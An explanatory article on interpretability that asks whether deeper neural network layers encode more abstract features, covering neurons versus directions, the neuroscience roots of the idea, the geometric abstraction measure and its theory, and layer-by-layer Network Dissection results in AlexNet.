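# Do Neurons in Deeper Layers of Neural Networks Encode More Abstract Features?

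## Neurons, layers and the belief that deeper means more abstract

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs for a large set of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Interpretability is the field that studies what the layers between input and output compute, which correct outputs alone don't reveal.

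In the standard textbook account of image networks, the first layers detect edges, later layers detect parts of objects, and the last layers detect whole objects, with a neuron for faces or cats somewhere near the end. "Deeper" here means further from the input. This account comes as much from neuroscience as from computing, and it combines several claims that need different experiments to test.

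### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron, or unit, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer's values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged as the neuron's activation. Another neuron in the example has large negative weights and a sum of about −3, so its activation is zero.

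A layer is a group of such neurons that receive the same inputs. The layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations for one input. In this three-neuron example, it is (0.67, 1.57, 0.00).

A layer with only two neurons can be drawn on graph paper, with the activation of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 on the vertical axis, so that every input is a point. Suppose a photo of a dog lands at (3, 0), a photo of a car at (0, 3), and a photo of a dog in a car at (2, 2). Reading neuron 1 means measuring how far right each point lies, where the dog scores highest, and reading neuron 2 means measuring how high up it lies, where the car does. We can just as well measure how far each point lies along an arrow drawn from the origin at 45 degrees. This reading is a weighted combination of the two neurons, with a weight of about 0.71 on each. It gives 2.1 for the dog,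 2.1 for the car and 2.8 for the dog in the car, which now scores highest.

Such an arrow is a direction. The page has infinitely many, one for every angle, and the two neurons are the directions along the axes, with all the weight on one neuron and none on the other. Likewise, a layer of 256 neurons has 256 axes, and a direction in it is any list of 256 weights. A random direction is one whose weights are drawn at random. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write φ(x) for the activation vector that input x produces and ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for the reading along direction v. A neuron is the special case in which one weight in v is 1 and the rest are 0.

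### Convolutional networks and transformers

Much of the older evidence comes from convolutional networks, which process images. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. The result is a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling steps then shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small region, so that a slight shift of the image makes little difference. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network typical of its time. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer. It has five convolutional layers, then two ordinary ones, then a final layer that gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes.

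Each feature map in that first layer holds 55 by 55 values, while an ordinary neuron holds one, and researchers disagree about what to call a neuron in this case. Feucht and Bau explain that some call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it, while others count the whole map as one neuron. From here on, "neuron" in a convolutional network means a whole channel.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a different layout. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads that list and adds to it instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward part, also known as the multilayer perceptron or MLP, feeds the stream into a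 set of hidden units called MLP neurons, which usually outnumber the stream's coordinates. It applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and adds a weighted sum of the results back to the stream. One can also read the stream's own coordinates, but no nonlinear function acts on them individually.

### Two ways to inspect a neuron

The simpler method is to collect a neuron's top-activating inputs. A researcher runs the network on a large set of images, preferably ones not used in training, ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looks at the top of the list. If the first ten all show dogs, the researcher labels the neuron a dog neuron.

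The other method, feature visualisation, makes a new image. Feucht and Bau trace it to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, who searched among all inputs of a fixed overall size for the one that activates a given neuron most. The search starts from random noise. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, describes how the program measures the neuron's activation, changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises it (a little brighter or greener, for example), and repeats this until a pattern emerges. Without further constraints, the result is often fine stripes and other high-frequency patterns. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, and keep the ones that make the images easier for people to understand. When Erhan ran the search on a network trained to read handwritten digits, neurons in early layers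 produced lines and curves in particular places, and neurons in late layers produced entire digits.

Both methods work for any direction v, not just a single neuron. One returns the inputs that activate v most, and the other returns a synthetic image for it.

### Where the belief came from

Around 1960 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and distinguished two types. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* reports that simple cells mostly respond to an edge or grating at one orientation, and that the exact position of the light and dark bands matters. Complex cells also prefer one orientation but respond across a wide range of positions. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the wiring Hubel and Wiesel proposed to explain simple cells. In their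 proposal, several cells in a relay station between the eye and cortex all feed one simple cell. Each relay cell covers its own small spot, and the spots lie along a line. According to *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics*, Hubel and Wiesel also held more generally that cells at each level of the visual system get their preferences from cells at the level below.

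Later recordings extended the series to cells sensitive to curvature in area V4, a later stage of visual cortex (Kreiman, 2019, *What do neurons really want*). Kreiman also recounts how Charles Gross and Robert Desimone found by chance that cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex fired vigorously when one of the investigators walked past, which led to the study of face cells.

Neuroscience supplied a second idea, the "grandmother neuron", a cell that stands for one category or even one person. In 2005 Kreiman was among the researchers who reported such cells in human patients. According to Feucht and Bau, one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry in costume, to drawings of her and to her written name. They add that Kreiman has since come to doubt this line of work. The hierarchy does not imply that grandmother neurons exist, because a visual system could build complex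 responses out of simple ones, level by level, without devoting a cell to any single category or person.

Researchers deliberately built the hierarchy into convolutional networks. The convolutional and pooling layers are directly inspired by simple and complex cells, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) note in their *Nature* review of deep learning. But the design fixes only the order of operations. Training sets the weights, so researchers had to examine trained networks to find out which patterns the filters detect.

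*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) contains some of the first convincing pictures of features becoming more abstract with depth. The group trained a network on unlabelled photographs of natural scenes. Its 24 first-layer filters became detectors of oriented edges, and many of the 100 in the second layer responded to contours, corners and angles. The edge detectors did not appear when the group removed a training term that keeps most units inactive most of the time. The pictures of face parts combining into faces come from a separate experiment, in which the group kept the first layer and trained two more layers on photographs from a single category. For these pictures the category was faces, so the upper layers had little else to represent. Lee and colleagues also scored how well each feature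 distinguished faces from cars and motorbikes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. When they trained the upper layers on a mixture of four categories, the third layer's features were again more specific to one category than the second's.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, named the grandmother neuron as their inspiration and tested whether a network could learn a face detector without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. They then tested every neuron on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces, using the activation threshold that best separated faces from other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the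 images correctly, compared with 71% for the best neuron in a one-layer network and 64.8% for always answering "no face". The 48 test images that activated the face neuron most, and an image generated to excite it, also fitted the face label. The same procedure found a neuron for human bodies, with 76.7% accuracy, and the "cat neuron", with 74.8%.

These accuracies are modest for such a famous result. The cat neuron is ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". The figures are also best cases, because the group chose both the neuron and its threshold using the same images on which it reported accuracy. But the faces in the training data did matter. When the group removed the frames in which a standard program had found a face and trained again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

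Zeiler and Fergus visualised the features of a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. They randomly selected channels in layers two to five and found each channel's nine strongest activations on images held back from training. They then traced each activation back to the pixels behind it by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the network's operations in reverse. Layer two responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer three to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Layer four responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer five to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The images that most strongly activated one channel in layer five had no obvious common subject, but the traced pixels showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

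By 2015 the sequence was settled enough to appear in a review article by LeCun and colleagues. They wrote that the first layer "typically" detects edges at particular orientations and locations, and the second "typically" detects motifs, which are small arrangements of edges. The third "may" assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts.

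Teachers still present it this way. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026, with a preface dated April 2020) cites that review and uses face recognition as the example, with edges in the first hidden layer, simple structures of edges in the second, noses or eyes in the third, and a face in the fourth. Plaat adds that the intermediate concepts can look counterintuitive to a person who inspects them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes the narrower claim that first-layer filters often turn into edge and blob detectors whatever the network's task. The idea of the grandmother neuron also persists in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), which says that hidden layers contain neurons for features like hairiness and number of legs, and that when the neurons for paws, fur, four legs and a tail all fire, the network may infer a dog.

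### Three claims in one

The textbook picture contains three claims. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) already lists them as separate findings in its related-work survey, each with its own citations.

Claim A is that layers grow more abstract with depth. It concerns a layer's whole activation vector, so it could be true even if no single neuron had a meaning that could be put into words. Zeiler and Fergus found that slightly shifting or rescaling an image changed the first layer's activation vector dramatically and the seventh layer's much less. They compared complete vectors, so their result is evidence only about Claim A. Claim A also needs a definition of "abstract", which isn't obvious. *Multiple View Neural Regression of a Facial Shape Model* (2026) presents the usual series of line segments, parts and whole objects, but its caption describes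 the deeper features as "more concrete".

Claim B is that single neurons encode the abstract features, so that a concept such as "face" has one neuron whose activation tracks it. The main alternative is a distributed representation, in which many neurons together represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Claim C is that neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that anyone who inspects neurons one at a time takes this for granted. They reported that the images that most activated random directions looked just as closely related as those for neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) offers two hypotheses. Either typical directions are meaningful, and neurons are meaningful because they are directions like any other, or training aligns meaningful features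 with neurons in particular.

The graph paper example shows that one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose dogs land near (2, 2), cars near (3, 0) and cats near (0, 3). The layer separates the three categories well, which supports A if earlier layers did not. But neuron 1 is high for both dogs and cars, neuron 2 is high for both dogs and cats, and the direction that singles out dogs is the diagonal, so B is false for dogs. In a bigger layer, B could be true and C false if some neuron picked out dogs but a random direction usually did so about as well. The reverse could happen if neurons made more sense than random directions but still captured only fragments of a concept. C is also not about depth, so it might be true of edge detectors in a first layer and false in deeper layers.

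Le and colleagues compared the face neuron with other neurons, with an untrained copy of the network and with 100,000 filters applied directly to the pixels, but not with random directions in its own layer. Their 81.7% result is therefore evidence about B but does not settle C.

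## What makes a feature abstract, and why depth might produce it

Claim A, that layers grow more abstract with depth, can mean several things because researchers have used "abstract" for at least five properties: a high rank on a human scale from colours to objects, invariance to surface changes, the amount of computation a feature needs, independence from particular words, and a parallel arrangement of activation vectors. A feature can have one of these properties without the others.

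### What "abstract" can mean

The textbook ordering of features from edges to parts to objects is a human ranking of abstractness, which psychologists who study words measure on two scales, concreteness and specificity. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) compared the two scales on more than 13,000 nouns. In terms of concreteness, "justice" is more abstract than "banana" because people associate it less with perception. In terms of specificity, "furniture" is more abstract than "rocking chair" because it covers more things. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists usually mean concreteness when they discuss abstraction, while computer scientists usually mean specificity. A dog detector is abstract only in terms of specificity, because it covers many breeds and poses but a dog is about as concrete as a banana. This may be why *Multiple View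 Neural Regression of a Facial Shape Model* describes deeper features as "more concrete".

Some evidence links the human ranking to depth in the brain. *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a 2015 imaging study by Taylor and colleagues, who defined each brain region's depth as its distance from the sensory areas. For each task, they measured how activity changed with depth. This trend correlated strongly with how abstract survey participants had rated the task.

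In their influential review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote that more abstract concepts are generally invariant to most local changes of the input. Researchers can measure this invariance without human ratings by changing one thing about an image, such as the lighting, and comparing the resulting change in the activation vector with the change that other alterations cause. Zeiler and Fergus did a version of this when they shifted and rescaled images.

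The amount of computation is the number of steps from the input to the feature. A single weighted sum of pixels can detect an edge, but detecting a dog takes more than one. Researchers have estimated this number for the features of a trained image network. In language models, an abstract feature is often one that does not depend on particular words, such as a feature that responds to "dog", "perro" and a description of a barking animal. One rough measure of this is token entropy, which is high when a feature's activations are spread over many tokens.

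A feature can be abstract in one of these senses but not in another. An example is the parity of a pixel count, meaning whether a black-and-white image has an odd or even number of black pixels. Parity takes a lot of computation, because every pixel matters and no single weighted sum gives the answer, but it doesn't correspond to any concept people use. Whether it counts as invariant depends on which changes are considered superficial. Scrambling all the pixels of a dog photo doesn't change the parity, but turning one white pixel black does.

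The other is a detector for the printed word "exit". In an image network, such a detector might work for any font, size, colour and position, which requires both invariance and a lot of computation. But it depends completely on that one word, so it stays inactive for a sign that reads "way out". In a language model, the same detector needs almost no computation. If "exit" is a single token, the model gives that token its own list of numbers before the first layer, and one weighted sum of those numbers can pick it out.

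From here on, "abstract" alone means that a representation keeps a concept constant while surface details change. Invariance and parallel geometry are two measures of this.

### Abstraction as parallel geometry

Suppose a layer represents pictures of squares and circles, each of them red or blue. Averaging the activation vectors within each group gives four points. Subtracting the red circle's point from the red square's gives a vector, u_red, which is the change that turns a red circle into a red square. Doing the same with the blue shapes gives u_blue. The abstraction of shape, written α, is the cosine similarity between the two:

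α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. α is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When α is 1, the direction for "square instead of circle" is the same whatever the colour. The abstraction of colour is defined the same way, with the two concepts swapped.

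The table below describes a layer with two neurons. The last two columns are for a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures activation along one direction and compares it with a threshold.

| Group average | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Probe reading | Reading relative to the midpoint for its colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.58 |
| Red square | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | +1.58 |
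| Blue circle | 1 | 4 | 2.21 | −1.26 |
| Blue square | 3 | 6 | 4.74 | +1.26 |

In this layer, u_red is (3, 1) and u_blue is (2, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Their lengths are 3.16 and 2.83, so α = 8 / 8.94 = 0.89.

If the probe is trained on red items only, the best direction is u_red scaled to length 1, with weights of 0.95 and 0.32, and the threshold is 1.58, halfway between the red readings. The blue square still has a higher reading than the blue circle, because u_blue points mostly the same way as u_red. But both blue readings are above 1.58, so the probe labels both items as squares. Moving the threshold to the midpoint of the blue readings corrects this.

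The gap between the two blue readings is 2.53, which equals the length of u_blue times α, so α predicts whether the probe transfers. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) turn this relationship into a formula for the error rate on blue items. If the readings scatter around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the threshold has moved to the blue midpoint, the error rate is about Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With σ = 1, the layer in the table gives about 10% errors. With α = 0, the error rate would be 50%, the same as guessing.

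A layer can have a low α and still encode the concept. If the blue square moves to (0, 7), u_blue becomes (−1, 3), which is at right angles to u_red, so the red-trained probe gives both blue shapes the same reading. But a probe trained on all four groups can still separate squares from circles, because twice neuron 1 plus neuron 2 is 7 for both squares and at most 6 for the circles.

Something similar happens in brains. The measure comes from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), for which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button, following one of two sets of rules that switched without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, a linear classifier could identify the rules in force from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy,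 but it did no better than chance when the group trained it on some conditions and tested it on others. They call accuracy in this second test cross-condition generalisation performance. Their parallelism score extends α to more than two pairs of conditions. It averages the cosines between all the difference vectors and takes the highest average among the possible ways of pairing up conditions.

Bernardi and colleagues point out that parallel vectors don't guarantee transfer. The test conditions may be so close together that noise hides the difference between them. The directions for the two concepts may also not be at right angles, in which case changing the colour shifts the shape reading, as it does in the table.

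Parallel geometry also differs from the other meanings of "abstract". If a layer discards colour entirely, the red and blue points coincide and α is 1, so full invariance implies perfect parallelism. The reverse doesn't hold, because α can be 1 in a layer that still represents colour. A high α doesn't require any computation either. If the input consists of one number for shape and one for colour, α is already 1 before the first layer.

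Pixel parity is at the other extreme. With two pixels (1 for black, 0 for white), the number of black pixels is odd for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Changing the first pixel to go from even to odd means adding (1, 0) if the second pixel is white and (−1, 0) if it is black. These vectors are opposite, so α is −1, the lowest possible value.

Because α depends only on lengths and angles, it doesn't change when all the points in a layer are rotated. A layer with one neuron for shape and another for colour would have α = 1, and so would the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, where both neurons respond to both concepts. A high α therefore supports Claim A but does not show whether single neurons carry the concepts. Neurons that respond to just one variable were rare in the monkey recordings.

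### The argument from depth

The classic reason to expect abstraction to grow with depth comes from a review by Bengio and colleagues, who wrote that more abstract concepts "can often be constructed in terms of less abstract ones". The argument has three premises: each layer builds new features out of the previous layer's, the network discards detail that is irrelevant to its task, and training pushes the later layers towards the target, such as the label "dog", which is itself abstract. They claimed only that depth "can potentially" have this effect, and later work has challenged each premise.

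**Later layers build on earlier ones.** If every layer computed new features from the previous layer's output, removing one should severely harm the network's performance. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) reviews experiments that removed layers to test this. Removing any layer from an older, non-residual network with 15 layers raised its error to around 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. Residual networks, or ResNets, add each block's output to its input, much as transformers do with the residual stream. Removing a layer from a ResNet usually did little harm, and even shuffling some of the layers of a 110-layer ResNet barely increased its error.

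A ResNet consists of a few stages, and the size of the representation changes only between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that the level of abstraction also changes between stages, while successive blocks within a stage refine a rough first estimate of the same features. They tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the difference between the blocks' estimates and the stage's final values averaged about zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) found that lower blocks changed the representation substantially, while most others refined it.

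Language models show a similar division. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot. Skipping one in the second half affected the next-token prediction just as much, but had little effect on the layers after it or on predictions for later tokens. The model did not use more layers for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. The researchers also fitted linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model that had been trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model performs the same computation in smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed the split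 between the halves and found that the share of layers that compose features stays about the same as models grow.

So the premise holds better for groups of layers than for single layers, and in these language models it holds mainly in the first half of the layers. This is compatible with Claim A as long as the claim isn't taken to mean that each layer adds a new level of abstraction. According to a 2016 textbook quoted by Greff and colleagues, a computation may be much deeper than the hierarchy of concepts it produces.

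Some measurements fit well with the idea that networks discard irrelevant detail. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Human Visual Cortex* reports that a measure of category information in people's brain activity rose from −6% in the first visual area to 40% at the front of the ventral temporal cortex, while shape information fell from 18% to 10%.

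Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, compared the final layers of many trained image networks with an untrained one. Training typically made the layers more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to an object's pose and the camera's viewpoint. It increased factorisation for all four properties. Factorisation is the degree to which the variation caused by one property lies in different directions from the variation caused by the others. A factorised layer retains a dog's pose in directions that don't interfere with recognising the dog. In neural recordings from monkeys, Lindsey and Issa rotated the average responses to different objects to reduce factorisation without changing invariance. This made classifiers significantly worse at identifying the objects.

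Transformers may not discard any information about their input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different input texts lead to different internal representations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that this applies only to real token sequences, since the individual operations can map different arbitrary vectors to the same result. Information can also be present without being easy to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the activations have only one possible source text, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. These findings are compatible with a weaker premise, that later layers make some details harder to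 read out or set them aside. Bengio and colleagues themselves recommended separating the factors behind the data while discarding as little information as practical.

**Training pushes later layers towards the target.** Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear classifier could read every split from the second hidden layer. But only the classifiers for the two trained splits generalised to digits left out of their training.

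However, the targets were arbitrary. A handwritten 1 does not look like a 3, and the network grouped them only because the training labels did. Training can therefore make any grouping abstract by the geometric measure, whether or not it is useful, and depth leads to abstract features only if the target is abstract. A language model is trained to predict one particular next token, such as "dog" rather than "perro", which is a reason to doubt that its last layers are its most abstract.

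### A theory of when depth helps

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues worked out this dependence on the target exactly. Their basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer, so the hidden activations are weighted sums of the inputs, and the outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activations. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large output weights. The data cover two concepts, here shape and colour, with two values each and equally many examples of each of the four combinations. The theory also assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer.

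The last assumption concerns geometry. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation vector of any group is then

m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d

where m is the overall average, a is the effect of shape and b the effect of colour. The vector d is the interaction, which is whatever red squares and blue circles have in common that the other two groups lack. The theory assumes that these vectors are at right angles to one another, in the inputs and the targets as well as in the hidden layer at the start.

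With this notation, u_red is 2a + 2d and u_blue is 2a − 2d. The shape effect is the same in both, and the interaction pulls them apart. Working out the cosine gives

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖d‖² / ‖a‖²

so ν measures how strong the interaction is relative to shape. The inputs have a value of their own, νx, and so do the targets, νy.

During training, the strength of each component in the hidden layer grows faster if that component is strong in the inputs and in the targets. The growth speeds up at first and slows down once the component is large. In the long run its strength is proportional to the square root of its input strength times its target strength. The hidden layer's ν therefore settles at √(νx νy), which gives the law for the end of training:

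α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

If νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.1, the inputs have an abstraction of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and the targets 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. The square root of 0.5 × 0.1 is about 0.224, so the hidden layer ends between the two, at 0.776/1.224 = 0.63. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the hidden layer's α becomes 1, as in ordinary classification with separate labels for shape and colour.

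To extend the law to more hidden layers, Yang and colleagues assume that all layers amplify a given component equally, so each layer multiplies ν by the same factor from inputs to targets. With three hidden layers and the same data, α rises from 0.33 in the inputs to 0.50, 0.63 and 0.74 in the hidden layers, and is 0.82 in the targets. The last hidden layer is more abstract than in the shallower network, where its α was 0.63. Adding layers brings its α closer to 0.82 but never above it.

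This happens only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the two values are swapped, abstraction falls with depth, from 0.82 at the inputs to 0.50 in the last of three hidden layers.

The result seems to conflict with a remark by Bengio and colleagues that stacking linear layers cannot produce more abstract representations, because several linear steps in a row amount to one. But the two use "abstract" in different senses. A linear network can raise α by stretching the shape direction and shrinking the interaction, though it can't compute anything new, such as pixel parity from pixels, however many layers it has.

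The law describes where training ends, but a real network may stop earlier. If the inputs and targets are abstract enough on average (their two α values add up to more than zero), α overshoots its final value and then falls back. With very small initial weights, α comes close to 1 and stays there so long that this value could look permanent.

### Nonlinear functions and tests on real networks

Neurons in real networks apply a nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues proved that, in a very wide network with one hidden layer, this function does not increase α if α is already positive. Their proof covers ReLU, its "leaky" variants and a smooth S-shaped function.

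This can happen with just two neurons, for example when neuron 1 receives the sum s + c and neuron 2 receives the difference s − c. Red squares are then at (2, 0), red circles at (0, −2), blue squares at (0, 2) and blue circles at (−2, 0). Both u_red and u_blue are (2, 2), so α is 1. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, which moves both kinds of circle to (0, 0). Now u_red is (2, 0) and u_blue is (0, 2), so α is 0. Neuron 1 responds only to red squares, and neuron 2 only to blue squares. If neuron 1 had received s alone and neuron 2 c alone, α would have stayed at 1 after ReLU. How much ReLU lowers α therefore depends on how the concepts line up with the neurons' axes, even though α itself doesn't depend on those axes.

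The activation function also affects what the network learns. In the linear model, targets without any interaction lead to α = 1 for any inputs. With ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, this holds only if νx is at most 1, so α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

To test the depth result, the group trained small ResNets on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, in which size, orientation and the colours of floor and wall varied at random. The last layer's final α was higher in deeper networks, and in an eight-layer network α rose from layer to layer. α also rose with depth in DINOv3, a large vision transformer, on the same kind of pictures.

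Researchers tested the effect of nonlinear functions in transformers by removing GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from the feed-forward part just before the activations they measured. In every layer of DINOv3, the abstraction of shape increased or stayed the same. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Abstraction increased for all 18 concepts, and probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

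The Gemma test covers only the end of the residual stream, so it provides no evidence about depth. It also measures an unusual kind of abstraction, in which the concept is the language itself. α is high if switching from English to Spanish changes the representation in the same way for every word. A representation that was independent of wording would be identical for "man" and "hombre", so switching languages would not change it.

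The group also reanalysed recordings from two areas of the macaque brain, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, which comes later in the visual pathway. They sorted the pictured objects by whether they were natural and whether they had limbs. Both concepts were significantly more abstract in inferior temporal cortex, and probes for them transferred better there. This agrees with the theory, though the comparison covers only two areas.

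The theory handles only two concepts, which the researcher must choose in advance. It covers depth only in linear networks, and nonlinear functions only in networks with a single hidden layer. In a deep network with ReLU, each layer's weights might raise α and its nonlinear function might lower it again, and no theorem yet establishes which effect is larger. The theory also predicts that depth raises abstraction only if νy is smaller than νx, and it is unclear whether this condition holds for language models. Yang and colleagues note that νy may be considerable in next-token prediction, because the target is a single word drawn from many possible continuations.

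## What image networks show layer by layer

Image classifiers are a favourable test of Claim A because they are trained to predict labels such as "dog" or "kitchen", which are far more abstract than pixels. Early evidence, such as Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, depended on researchers' own judgement of what a neuron's top-activating images had in common. Later studies computed a score instead, or asked hundreds of paid participants. Their results concern both how abstract a neuron's concept is and how easily people can work out what the concept is, which are different properties. A neuron for the colour red is easy to interpret, but colours are at the bottom of the human ranking from colours to objects. A neuron for grief would be abstract, but people might struggle to see what its top-activating images had in common.

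### Scoring neurons against labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each neuron by how well it outlines a known concept. Its dataset, Broden, combines five labelled image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

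Each neuron (a whole channel) produces a grid of activations for every image. For each neuron, the group found the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged each grid to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. Then they compared this area, M, with the labelled area of each concept, L, using intersection over union (IoU):

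IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels covered by both the neuron's marked area and the concept's label, divided by the number covered by at least one of them, with each count summed over the images that have labels of the relevant type. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. A neuron counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept is above 0.04, and it is assigned the concept with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for, so ten dog detectors count once.

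The 0.04 threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not how the networks ranked. The threshold is harder to reach for colours than for small objects. Every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of all pixels, while a neuron marks about 0.5%. Even if everything the neuron marked had that colour, its IoU would be only about 0.055.

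### From colours to objects in AlexNet

The group applied the method to AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. They used one version trained to classify objects in ImageNet and one trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. In both, colour and texture detectors dominated conv1 and conv2, and conv5 had more object and part detectors.

They also had people interpret the neurons of the scene network. Three raters wrote a short phrase for each neuron after seeing its top-activating image patches, and other raters judged whether the phrase was valid. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, sorts the neurons that passed this check by type of description:

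| Layer | Neurons with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object | Part, scene or material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 |

The columns on the right use the human ranking of abstraction, and they broadly support the textbook account. Object neurons rise from 2% of conv1 to 45% of conv5. But the biggest jump comes early, between conv2 and conv3, and there is no separate stage for parts. Conv3, the first layer with part neurons, has 13 of them and 109 object neurons. In conv5, 35 neurons still respond to colours or textures.

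The second column shows how easy the neurons are to interpret. It also rises overall, with a dip at conv2, but much less steeply than the share of object neurons. Raters accepted no description for about a quarter of the neurons in conv5.

The automatic labels are less reliable than these human descriptions, especially in early layers. Raters approved the automatic label for 37% of the interpretable neurons in conv1 and 71% in conv5, compared with 82% and 91% for the human phrases. This is because Broden, the list of concepts behind the labels, has 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, which is too few to describe most conv1 neurons. Some of the increase in automatically labelled detectors with depth therefore comes from the list of concepts rather than from the network.

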